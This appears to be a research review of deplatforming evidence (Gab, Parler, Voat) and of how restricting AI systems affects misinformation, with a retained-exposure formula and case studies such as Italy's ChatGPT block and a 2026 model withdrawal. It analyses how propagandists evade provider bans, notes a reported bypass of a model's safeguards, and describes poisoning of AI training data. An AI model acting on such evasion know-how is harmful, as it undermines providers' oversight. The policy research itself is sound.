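Posting on Gab rose sharply after the Capitol riot. Buntain and colleagues collected 17.5 million public posts from September 2020 to April 2021. The number rose from about 58,000 a day in the month before the riot to 129,000 a day in the month after. By April it had fallen to 74,000 a day, which was still above the level before the riot, though more than three-quarters of the increase was gone.

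Hate speech on Gab rose and stayed high, while on Twitter and Reddit it spiked around the riot and did not settle clearly below its December level. In tests, only 44% of the posts that the team's classifier flagged as hate speech were hate speech. But its error rate stayed fairly steady over time, and Perspective showed a similar pattern, so the increase on Gab is probably real.

Buntain and colleagues explicitly avoid saying that the bans caused these changes. The riot and the publicity about the bans could have drawn people to Gab who had never been banned. The study also tracked total posts, so it cannot separate newcomers from existing users who changed how they wrote.

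Newcomers can affect people who were already on the receiving site. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) examined general-interest communities on Voat during successive waves of Reddit bans. Toxicity doubled in the largest, a humour community. Few newcomers became central members, so the increase seems to have come more from their number than from a few dominant users. Counting only what banned users post after they move would miss this harm.

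### Closing Parler

Gab may also have grown because Amazon stopped hosting Parler on 11 January 2021. Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, had about 2.3 million daily users and stayed offline until 25 February. The closure shut out even users who had broken no rules.

*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used two panels of people whom the Nielsen Company pays to let it record what they do online, one with 76,677 desktop users and the other with 36,028 mobile users. Unlike the Gab and Gettr studies, it included people who read without posting, and it covered ten fringe sites besides Parler, including Gab, Rumble, BitChute and Telegram.

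Across the panels, people used fringe sites more while Parler was offline than before. People who had never used Parler could have accounted for that increase, so the researchers also ran a difference-in-differences analysis. It compared 344 people who had each spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 who had spent that long on other fringe sites but not on Parler. The researchers matched the two groups by demographic characteristics and earlier activity.

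| Change in the chance of a visit on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe sites together | No significant change | No significant change |

For example, if Parler users would otherwise have visited another fringe site on 30% of days, the desktop estimate means they did so on about 41%. The first two rows do not have to add up to the third, because someone who visited both Parler and Gab on the same day counts only once in the total.

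The increase on other sites is fairly well established. The finding that total use did not fall is less precise, because a study of under 1,000 people could have missed a moderate change. The study also counted days with a visit, so it did not measure whether people spent less time on the new sites or saw less misinformation there. The closure also coincided with Twitter's mass bans. Parler users may have been more likely than the comparison group to follow Trump or to lose their own Twitter accounts that week, and either could have led them to use Gab even if Parler had stayed online.

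### Why banning a person and closing a site have different effects

The Parler result seems to conflict with the fall in attention to banned influencers. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people came across the material in different ways. Many people on Twitter saw Alex Jones's posts because a friend had shared them or because he was in the news, and few of them would have looked for him elsewhere after Twitter banned him. Parler's users had already sought out and joined a fringe site, and when it closed, they went to another one.

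The alternatives also differed. Someone who left Parler could find similar people and posts on Gab, Telegram or Rumble, but an influencer banned from Twitter had no similar site with as many users. This explanation fits the evidence well, although no study has tested it directly. The two studies also measured different things, since one tracked readers and the other tracked interest in particular people. A banned influencer could keep nearly all of his committed fans and still lose most of the public's attention.

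This makes the influencer bans a weak precedent for restricting the use of AI to produce misinformation. People who want an AI system to write fake news seek one out, as Parler's users sought out fringe content. The Parler closure is the closer comparison if one provider turns them away and a similar system is available.

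## Theory: what must carry over from platforms to AI systems

Parler's closure is a good comparison for only some AI restrictions. A platform can remove an account or a single post, reduce someone's audience, or take down an entire site. AI providers have a similar range of measures, but their users lose different things and have different alternatives.

### Matching the measures

Among restrictions on AI systems, an account ban looks most like its platform counterpart, but a ban from OpenAI's ChatGPT doesn't take away a user's followers, as a Twitter ban does, because ChatGPT users have none. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* lists as a basic difference that social media connect users to one another, while people usually use a generative AI system alone.

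A refusal resembles removing a post, except that it happens before anyone can read the content. A false post can spread for hours before a platform acts. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues that AI moderation is probably much more effective than platform moderation because the same company generates and moderates the content. That seems right for what appears in the company's own chatbot. But a provider that refuses to write an article can't stop the user from getting it elsewhere and posting it on Twitter, while Twitter can remove the post from the place where people would read it.

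Refusals may drive away fewer users than removals do, because a chatbot often gives a milder answer without saying that it has held something back. Some users won't realise that another system would have given them more, so a quiet refusal, like demotion, gives them little reason to leave.

Throttling and reach reduction both let users keep their accounts, but throttling limits how much they can produce, while reach reduction limits how many people see it. Suppose a page posts ten fake stories a day. If Facebook halves the page's reach, half as many people see each story. If an AI provider halves the page's output, the page posts five stories, and everyone who would have seen those five still does. The owner will presumably drop the five weakest stories, so the page could lose far fewer than half its readers.

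Withdrawing an AI system is closer to the closure of Parler than to Twitter's bans, since it shuts out people who broke no rules and leaves similar services open. Parler's users had to find one another again on Gab or Telegram. Chatbot users don't have to regroup in this way, so they would probably switch services at least as readily.

None of these measures works on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The nearest equivalent is for a download site to stop offering the model, which would prevent only new downloads from that site. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face, one such site, adopted content rules for models, with some terms borrowed from social media policies.

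### Retained exposure in production use

For people who use AI to make content for others, the effect of a restriction depends on the switch share (*s*), the output ratio (*v*) and the audience ratio (*a*). Multiplying them gives the retained exposure, *R*, which is the exposure to restricted users' misleading content after the restriction as a share of what it was before:

*R* = *s* × *v* × *a*

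The switch share, *s*, measures activity rather than people. Suppose a provider bans ten customers who together made 100 fake stories. If only one of them moves to another system, and that customer made 90 of the stories, *s* is 0.9, not 0.1.

In a platform case, suppose that half of the restricted activity moves from Twitter to Gab and that the people who move post twice as much there. For the audience ratio, we can use the average follower counts that Ali and colleagues found, 167 on Gab and 7,764 on Twitter:

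*R* = 0.5 × 2 × 167/7,764 ≈ 0.02, or about 2%

In an AI case, suppose that 80% of the activity moves to another system, that the users make 90% as much with it, and that they publish to the same followers as before:

*R* = 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72, or 72%

The values of *s* and *v* are illustrative in both cases. The assumption that output doubles on Gab is deliberately pessimistic, because the better evidence suggests that people post about as much after moving, or somewhat less.

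Follower counts also don't measure views, but even if each Gab follower were ten times as likely as a Twitter follower to see a post, *R* would still be only about 22%.

The audience ratio accounts for the whole difference in *R* between the two cases. Without it, the platform case retains 100% of the earlier output and the AI case only 72%. If the banned Twitter users had kept their audience, *R* would be 100%. If the refused AI users had lost as much of their audience as people who moved to Gab, *R* would be about 1.5%. To lower *R* to 2% without reducing the audience, the AI provider would have to stop nearly 98% of the activity.

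The audience ratio could fall below one in the AI case if the substitute made an operation easier for platforms to catch. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) describes how older networks of fake accounts often exposed themselves by posting the same text repeatedly. Language models can word every post differently. If a model refused and the operator went back to copying and pasting, Facebook might notice and close the pages. The refusal would then have worked by helping the platform's moderators, though no one has measured how often this happens.

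### When the user wants an answer

When people use an AI system to get answers, they are also the audience, so the output and audience ratios don't apply. The relevant ratio is the substitute's error rate divided by the restricted system's. Multiplying this ratio by the switch share gives the fraction of the harm that remains.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot how to register to vote, and it gives 100 of them a wrong answer. The provider then makes it decline such questions, and 900 people ask elsewhere, so *s* is 0.9. If the substitute is wrong 15% of the time, the error ratio is 1.5 and 135 people get a wrong answer, which is 135% of the earlier harm. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.5 and 45 people get a wrong answer. At this switch share, refusing leads to more wrong answers if the substitute's error rate is above about 11%.

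This assumes that people are equally likely to believe what they read in both places. It also counts the 100 people who gave up as a success, although they still don't know how to register.

A provider can influence where people go next, for example by having the chatbot link to the election authority when it declines to answer. If most people follow the link, the substitute's error rate should be close to zero. Platforms had less opportunity to do this when they banned someone, since the banned person chose the new site.

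Near the end of the 2024 US election campaign, Google and OpenAI restricted their chatbots' answers about the election, while Perplexity kept answering and said its product was highly accurate. This comes from *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Whether the restrictions helped depends on where people took their questions instead and how often they got wrong answers there. Estimating this takes controlled tests.

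### What users can switch to

A user who can't get something from one AI system has four main alternatives. The costs below are rough judgements.

| User | Another hosted model | Open-weight model | Human writers and older tools | Search or social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | A few minutes, often free | A suitable computer and some skill | An evening's work | Free, and already familiar |
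| Content business | New accounts and some reprogramming | A set-up cost spread over many articles | Wages for every article | Other sites' stories, free to copy |
| Campaign | Little effort, but a risk of embarrassment | A contractor's fee | Often already on the payroll | Real clips to cut or mislabel |
| State-backed operation | Fresh accounts and a way to hide its location | Affordable, and no provider can watch | Existing staff | Its own outlets and other people's posts |

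The switch share depends on users' motivation as well as on how hard it is to switch. A casual user who wanted a fake picture of a politician as a joke could get one elsewhere in minutes but may not bother. A state-backed operation employs people to keep going. Russian operators whose accounts OpenAI closed had already been using VPNs, which hide a user's location, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. Such operations can also do some of their work without AI. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what one Russian front organisation published came from human researchers in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for.

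*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser 2023) gives the most detailed estimates of these costs. It models a propagandist who needs short social media posts and can hire writers, use a hosted model whose provider watches for misuse, or run an open-weight model. Reports about Russian operations suggest that a human-written post costs about $0.44 on average. With a model, a worker reads the drafts and publishes the usable ones. If reading a draft is five times as fast as writing a post, the model saves money as long as more than about one draft in five is usable. Across the paper's whole range of assumptions, the break-even point averages one usable draft in four.

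Musser assumes that after a provider closes a propagandist's account, a worker needs between half an hour and two hours to regain access, which costs about $7 at the wages Musser uses. Bans therefore add little expense unless they are frequent. If the only alternative is human writers, frequent bans can add about $3.5 million to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts, because the propagandist will tolerate many bans before giving up the language model.

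An open-weight model reduces that figure sharply. If it produces usable posts 90% as often as the hosted one, the most that bans can add is under $250,000. The propagandist switches as soon as the bans cost more than reading the extra drafts, which happens when the provider catches roughly one output in 500. (Musser also gives $740,000 for two models that are closer in quality, with 75% and 70% of drafts usable, but the paper's own formula gives a figure nearer $100,000.)

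Small operations have less reason to switch to an open-weight model. Musser estimates that spending $600 to adapt one saves money only above about 130,000 posts, if the hosted model is equally good and its provider catches one output in 1,000. Someone who wants fifty fake stories about a polling station would do better to open another account with the hosted provider. Propagandists also don't always choose the cheapest method. By 2023, people had found networks of Twitter accounts posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, presumably because the operators had pasted its output without reading it. Operators this careless may not set up their own model even when it would save them money.

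The estimates use 2023 prices and Russian wages, and they treat every usable post as equally good. A weaker model might produce less persuasive posts, but two studies suggest that this matters less than one might think. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) found that articles from GPT-3, now a very old model, could be as persuasive as real foreign propaganda with some human editing or selection. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a small open-weight model trained to choose persuasive messages persuaded people at least as well as GPT-4o, a much larger hosted model. An output ratio near one therefore seems reasonable for a determined user who can get another model.

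The ratio would be lower if no AI system were available. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. They then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, and the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period before the change. If losing every AI tool reversed this increase, *v* would be 1/2.4, or about 0.42, and *R* would fall to 42% even if everyone carried on and kept their audience. But the operators may also have changed other things, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

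### Distribution and demand

In *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan dispute the assumption in these calculations that twice as many fake stories mean twice as much exposure. They argue that the hard part of disinformation has always been distributing it, and that AI makes it cheaper to produce without giving propagandists new abilities.

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that producing more misinformation would increase consumption only if some demand were unmet. The internet already contains far more misinformation than anyone reads. Most people see very little of it, and the small group who seek it out, because they have strong political views or low trust in institutions, can already find what they want.

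Even content that finds readers may not persuade them. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1.7 million American voters received an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effects. The paper also points out that most people get their news from a few sources they trust, which have a reputation to lose if they publish fakes.

If this is right, restricting production may achieve little even when nobody switches. If a page publishes fifty fake stories a day and its followers have time to read five, halving its output leaves them twenty-five to choose from, and they may still read five. The formula would then give an *R* of 50% even though exposure had hardly changed. Banning the page from Facebook would work much better because it removes the distribution. But the same argument implies that AI has added little misinformation to people's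 reading, so there is less harm for a restriction to prevent.

In support, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections from a list kept by the magazine WIRED. They judged 39 deceptive and estimated that, in each case, someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. For example, a voice actor could have recorded the robocall that imitated Joe Biden and told people in New Hampshire not to vote. They also cite a News Literacy Project count that found cruder fakes, such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, were seven times as common as AI content in the US election.

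This is good evidence about single pieces of content that attracted attention, but weaker evidence about bulk text. WIRED could list only known cases, and thousands of ordinary-looking comments are much harder to notice than a robocall imitating the president. A few hundred dollars is also cheap for one robocall, but 10,000 different ones at that price would cost millions of dollars.

Simon and Altay accept that AI content could matter more where little other information is available, such as on a subject few people have written about. The 2023 paper also notes that most of the evidence comes from rich democracies with many competing news outlets.

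### Cost, volume and conversation

Critics of the distribution argument reply that cheaper production matters because distribution is already cheap. In a comment reproduced in Election Law Blog's *Joshua Tucker in the Hill*, the political scientist Joshua Tucker says that social media lowered the barriers to spreading misinformation, that AI has now lowered the barriers to making it, and that the combination should worry people. Propagandists can also put the money they save on writing toward advertising or more accounts. Musser estimates the saving at about $3 million over ten million posts if three-quarters of a model's drafts are usable. But Musser also notes that running a network of fake accounts can cost more than writing its posts, so cheaper writing doesn't remove the main expense.

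Publishing many articles can also help a propagandist even if not every article finds readers. Wack and colleagues think that most of DC Weekly's articles served to make it look like a real newspaper, which gave cover to a small number of carefully invented stories. Members of the US Congress repeated one of these stories, which claimed that Ukraine's president had bought yachts. Some propaganda may not even need human readers. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of sites with few visitors, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. Limited human attention does not constrain this tactic, which could lead chatbots to give more wrong answers.

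They worry most that AI could take over part of the distribution. One operator might run thousands of AI personas that join online communities, like each other's posts and make a fringe opinion look popular. Recommendation systems might then show it to more real people. If so, an operator who lost access to AI would lose audience as well as output, and the audience ratio would fall below one. This would make AI restrictions much more like Twitter's bans.

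Human-run operations give some idea of how much room there is for improvement. On Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The worry about AI personas is still mostly about the future. As of October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, 2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Platforms could also remove the personas themselves, whichever model produced them.

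The most serious objection is that an AI system can hold personal conversations with thousands of people at once, while a person can manage only a few. Simon, Altay and Mercier set this possibility aside as speculative in 2023, but that is no longer reasonable. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems and people try to change British participants' minds on political issues. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

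These participants had agreed to take part, but outside an experiment someone has to start the conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) used Facebook-style ads on Meta's platforms to try to start conversations. In one trial, which offered people $1 to chat, 73 of the 8,253 users who saw the ad (fewer than 1%) had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages.

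Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video ads. This comparison favours the chatbot because it assumes that conversations work as well in real life as in the experiment, but that ads have only 1% of their experimental effect, the lowest figure any of their 12 experts gave. With the median expert's figure of 14%, ads would cost about $7 per voter persuaded. More persuasive models would lower the chatbot's cost per voter, as would people's growing habit of talking to chatbots about politics of their own accord, but reaching people was still the main difficulty in 2025.

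Hackenburg and colleagues' results also suggest one way throttling might work. When they made the AI write about 50 words per message and wait about a minute and a half before replying, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. But the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, and an operator could run many copies at once. Limiting the number of conversations per account would probably do more than slowing each one down, at least until the operator opened more accounts or moved to another provider.

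### Banning a few accounts or restricting everyone

Refusals, throttling and withdrawal usually affect many people who were doing nothing wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI and found that half were not deceptive. Candidates and their supporters used it for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they seemed to want better material, such as a translated speech, rather than to mislead anyone. Journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to report news that could have brought government retaliation. A rule against all AI-generated political content would have blocked these uses as well as the deceptive ones.

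Banning accounts can be much narrower than refusing requests on a whole topic. Suppose a provider has a million users, 1,000 of whom make misleading political content. If it bans 1,000 accounts and is wrong about 10% of them, 100 people lose access unfairly and 100 offenders remain. If it instead refuses every request about elections, and 5% of its users have a legitimate one, about 50,000 people are refused unfairly. If misuse is as concentrated as misinformation sharing was on Twitter, even a few well-chosen bans could prevent much of it. The provider would have to monitor everyone's requests to find those accounts, which reduces privacy even for people who keep their access.

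The broader restriction would stop the 100 offenders whom the bans missed from using this provider's system for election content, but it would not make it harder for them to use another system. Providers would have to act together to do that, as *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* points out. All their customers would then lose legitimate uses, while open-weight models would remain available.

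When people ask a chatbot questions, there is usually no small group of offenders to ban, because the people asking have done nothing wrong. A provider that wants to prevent wrong answers about voting has to improve the chatbot's answers or withhold them from everyone. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, declining to answer 1,000 questions prevents 100 wrong answers and withholds 900 correct ones.

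## Natural experiments in which access to an AI system was cut

The switch shares and output ratios in the AI examples so far were assumptions. Better estimates could come from occasions when many people suddenly lost access to an AI system. Researchers have studied two of these in some detail. Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over privacy concerns, and in June 2026 the US government, citing national security, forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Neither case was related to misinformation, and most of the data describe computer programmers, but both are useful evidence of what people do when one AI tool disappears and others remain.

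### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT starting the next day. It argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The block covered everyone in Italy and ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, which completes code as they type and runs on OpenAI's technology. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard also stayed available, according to the main study of the block. But both had launched only weeks earlier, and Google had opened Bard only in the US and the UK, so Italians probably had fewer substitutes than this suggests.

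GitHub, a site where many programmers store and share code, keeps a public record of what each user does. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used this record to compare 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. They concluded that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

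The 50% is the fall in the chance that a user published a release (a packaged version of a program that other people can install) on a given day, which is a much narrower measure than output. That chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4%, and only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. About 960 of the Italian users did, which makes the whole effect roughly 23 fewer occasions, over two days, on which someone published a release. The same users' total activity on GitHub did not detectably change.

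A year later, the researchers replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison countries. They used a difference-in-differences design, with the four working days from 27 March as the before period and the four from 3 April as the after period. Their main outcome was whether a user did anything productive on GitHub on a given day, such as adding code or reviewing someone else's. About 23% of users did so on an average day, and the block made no clear difference to that share.

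Kreitmeir and Raschky then split the users by account age. Experienced users' overall output did not change systematically, though they resolved somewhat fewer reported problems. Less experienced users became about 2 percentage points more likely to do something productive, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, or that it distracted them.

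The increase in beginners' output is weak evidence, because the researchers tested many outcomes in several groups, and some differences will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-values for output ranged from 0.09 to 0.18, depending on the definition. The evidence for an increase in accepted changes was much stronger after correction.

The headline result probably changed mostly because the second paper used a different measure. Releases are rare, so a few can move the average a long way, and the first paper found no clear effect on its broader measures. The 50% figure should therefore not be cited as a fall in output. The second paper covers more than four times as many users and divides them by experience instead of affiliation, which is how it found the opposite effect on beginners.

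Four working days is also a short time to judge a programmer's work, a criticism that Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) make in *Beyond Code*. Their study covers the eight weeks before the block, the four weeks it lasted and the four weeks after it. They found that Italian developers became less productive and took up fewer new programming languages.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | Kreitmeir and Raschky, second paper | Bonabi and colleagues |
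|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | 8,193 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Main measure | Publishing a release | Any productive action that day | Projects started, code added and changes proposed |
| Result for Italy | About 50% lower for two business days, among affiliated users only | No clear overall change | 6.4% lower |

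The two studies' results for beginners also conflict. In the longer study, Bonabi and colleagues found that ChatGPT raised productivity mainly for less experienced developers, so losing it should have hurt them most. Both results could be right if beginners worked better for a few days without ChatGPT's errors and then got stuck on problems it would have solved, but nobody has tested this.

The 6.4% is an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If only a fifth of them had been using it, and the block didn't affect the rest, output among the users would have fallen by about 32%. The researchers checked whether developers had switched to other AI systems or bypassed the block, and concluded that neither was likely to have changed the estimates much. Many Italian developers in 2023 therefore seem not to have found a full replacement within four weeks. This is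 the best evidence that cutting off an AI system can reduce what its users produce, but it comes from a time when ChatGPT had few rivals.

### Getting around a national block

A user who returns to ChatGPT through a VPN retains as much exposure as one who switches to an equally good service.

In both of their papers, Kreitmeir and Raschky looked for signs that people in Italy were getting around the block. On its first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than the pattern in other EU countries would have predicted, on an index from 0 to 100. Over the week they averaged about 21 points higher. The index is relative to a country's own searches, so it doesn't show what share of Italians looked for a VPN. The researchers also counted users of Tor, free software that hides where a connection comes from. Ordinary use of Tor barely changed, but use of its unlisted entry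 points, which are harder for websites to detect, rose by about 9%.

In 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky took these figures as evidence that Italians were getting around the block. The 2024 paper has the same estimates but calls them tentative evidence, which is a better description. Someone who searches for a VPN may never install one, and neither source records whether anybody reached ChatGPT. Many employers also prohibit VPNs on work computers. Sales figures from VPN companies are weaker evidence still, because the companies can use a surge in demand as advertising and a sale doesn't show which sites the customer wanted to visit.

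Evidence from countries with longer-lasting restrictions suggests that many people get around blocks. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) examined preprints (papers released before peer review) in computing, engineering and biomedicine. Scientists in countries where ChatGPT was prohibited generally used it more for writing than scientists elsewhere, probably because many of them write in English as a second language and have more use for the help. The study found no sign that the restrictions reduced use, though this is hard to establish by comparing countries that differ in so many ways. It also did not directly measure how people got access, but it describes a market in workarounds that grew up soon after ChatGPT's launch.

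Scientists, like influence operations, have a strong reason to find a workaround and plenty of time to do it. Neither the Italian data nor the preprints show how many casual users gave up.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released a powerful model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5, or to give any foreign person access to either. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans.

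The department's letter didn't explain the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards that helped find software flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were equally capable.

Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models all stayed available. Lawfare wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on competitors' models with comparable hacking abilities. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reproduces.

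The best data on where users went come from Hua (2026), *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. Anthropic's coding tool normally adds a line to a programmer's work naming the model that helped. Hua used these lines to follow 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, and counted their pull requests (proposals to add code to a project).

| Period | Pull requests naming Fable 5 | All pull requests per developer per day |
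|---|---|---|
| Before Fable 5's release | None | 4.8 |
| First three days of access | 82.3% | Not given |
| Suspension | 0.9% | 5.0 |
| First two weeks after its return | 26.9% | 5.2 |

Fable 5 almost disappeared from these developers' work within a day. During the suspension, 74.6% of their pull requests with a Claude label named Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that scored about 11 percentage points lower on a standard coding test. Any work they moved to an OpenAI model would not be counted in that share. The daily total of all pull requests, whatever tool the developer used, didn't fall.

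In the formula for retained exposure, the switch share multiplied by the output ratio was therefore close to one. Hua warns that there was no reliable comparison group for the daily totals, so the developers might have done more if they had kept Fable 5. For the proportion of pull requests accepted within a week, the comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised this proportion by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). This is a poor test of quality, though, because 95% of the accepted pull requests in a sample had been accepted by the person who wrote them.

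Switching was also unusually easy. The developers had had Fable 5 for only three days, so most were returning to a model they had used the week before, from the same company and in the same program. People who try a new model within three days of its release are also probably quicker than most to change tools. A propagandist whose account is banned loses all of that provider's models and has to set up somewhere else. The Fable case is therefore a better guide to the effect of withdrawing one model while keeping a slightly weaker one available than to the effect of an account ban.

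There is much less evidence that users moved to other companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) looked at traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies. Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last week of June, while the share of GLM, a family of Chinese models, rose from zero to 6.7%. The article concludes that most of the share Anthropic lost went to GLM.

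That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, came out four days after the suspension began and would presumably have attracted customers anyway. The starting figure of zero also seems to leave out the previous GLM model, which already handled nearly 2% of the traffic by the article's daily counts. Anthropic's traffic in the last week of June was about 5% below its peak but still higher than in the week before Fable 5 was released. The figures count text processed rather than people, so they can't show whether any customers moved from Fable 5 to GLM.

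Hammond (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the government's limits on Fable 5, and then rebounded. Some customers may have spent their money with a rival, while others may have waited for the model to return.

### Partial limits

Fable 5 came back with restrictions, which allows a rough comparison between throttling and withdrawal. According to Techzine's *Fable 5 promotion extended, GPT-5.6 on the way*, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it and had to pay extra beyond that. Under these terms, the share of pull requests naming Fable 5 was 26.9%, about a third of its June level.

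The cap can't explain all of that drop, since many developers could have used Fable 5 for more of their work without reaching it. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that the system now also passed some coding tasks to Opus 4.8 automatically. Price mattered too. By August, according to Hammond, companies were spending only about 11% of their Anthropic budgets on Fable 5, mainly because it was expensive and older models could do most of the work. Developers opened about as many pull requests under the cap as they had during the suspension. The suspension and the cap both greatly reduced use of Fable 5 without visibly reducing what its users produced.

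In January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI limited image generation by its chatbot Grok on X to paying subscribers, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Other companies' image generators remained available in both countries. The paywall could have been a good test of whether users switch to other tools, because it affected free users but not subscribers. But there seem to be no published figures on how many free users paid, stopped or went to another image generator. The restrictions were again a response to harms other than misinformation, although a tool that can make fake sexualised images of real people can presumably also make a fake picture of a politician taking a bribe.

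### Measuring exposure to misinformation

The Italian and Fable studies measured code, searches, traffic and revenue. Nobody counted misleading posts, or the people who saw them, before and after access was cut.

Researchers would have struggled to learn much from such a count. Both restrictions applied to everyone, and very few of the people affected would have been using the system to mislead people. Suppose that 2% of the misleading posts Italians saw in March 2023 had come from ChatGPT. Even if the block had stopped all of them, exposure would have fallen by only 2%, and a busy news week could easily have hidden that drop.

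A better study would start with the people who make misleading content, as the best research on banned Reddit forums started with the forums' members. An AI provider could list the operators whom it had caught using its model to write misleading posts and whose public pages it had identified. It would ban a random half immediately and the rest six weeks later, using those still waiting as the comparison group. The main outcome would be the number of views each operator's misleading posts received on all platforms during those six weeks. Reviewers would judge the posts without knowing who had been banned.

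If the banned operators averaged 30,000 views and the others 50,000, retained exposure would be 60%. The researchers could also count posts and views per post to see whether views fell because operators posted less or because each post had a smaller audience. They would need help from other providers to learn which systems the banned operators had moved to.

The obvious objection is that the provider would knowingly let some propagandists keep their access for six weeks. The provider could limit the study to minor cases or use delays that already exist. If its investigators have a backlog, for instance, they could take the cases in random order.

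A recent experiment offers a template for studying people who ask chatbots questions. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers recruited 625 active ChatGPT users in the US who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week and assigned them to stop using it for either one day or two weeks. Because participants had to avoid all AI systems, the study couldn't measure switching between them.

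A version for misinformation would instead randomly assign half of the participants to have one chatbot decline their questions about voting, while leaving every other source open to them. The other half would keep the unrestricted chatbot. Before an election, both groups would take a test on registration deadlines and voting rules, and their browsing records would show where they had gone for answers. The outcome would be the number of false beliefs in each group, with "don't know" answers counted separately so that people who gave up looking weren't counted as well informed. People who will give up a chatbot for $40 a week may depend on it less than those who refuse, so the study could underestimate how many people would look for another chatbot.

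## Case reports of influence operations and political campaigns using AI

Until someone runs experiments like these, the best evidence about propagandists who lose access to an AI system comes from reports that security companies, journalists and AI providers have written about particular influence operations. The reports show that some operators carried on after a refusal or a ban and that several used more than one AI system, but they don't show how common either is.

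### CopyCop's fake newspapers

In March 2024, the security company Recorded Future identified a network of fake news sites, which it named CopyCop and others call Storm-1516. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes about a dozen connected sites with names such as The Boston Times and London Crier. They had published more than 19,000 articles by March, not counting those on DC Weekly, an older site in the same network. The company concluded that someone in Russia very likely ran the network, because one of the servers was there, the sites shared security certificates and visitor-tracking software, and known Russian propaganda outlets spread their stories.

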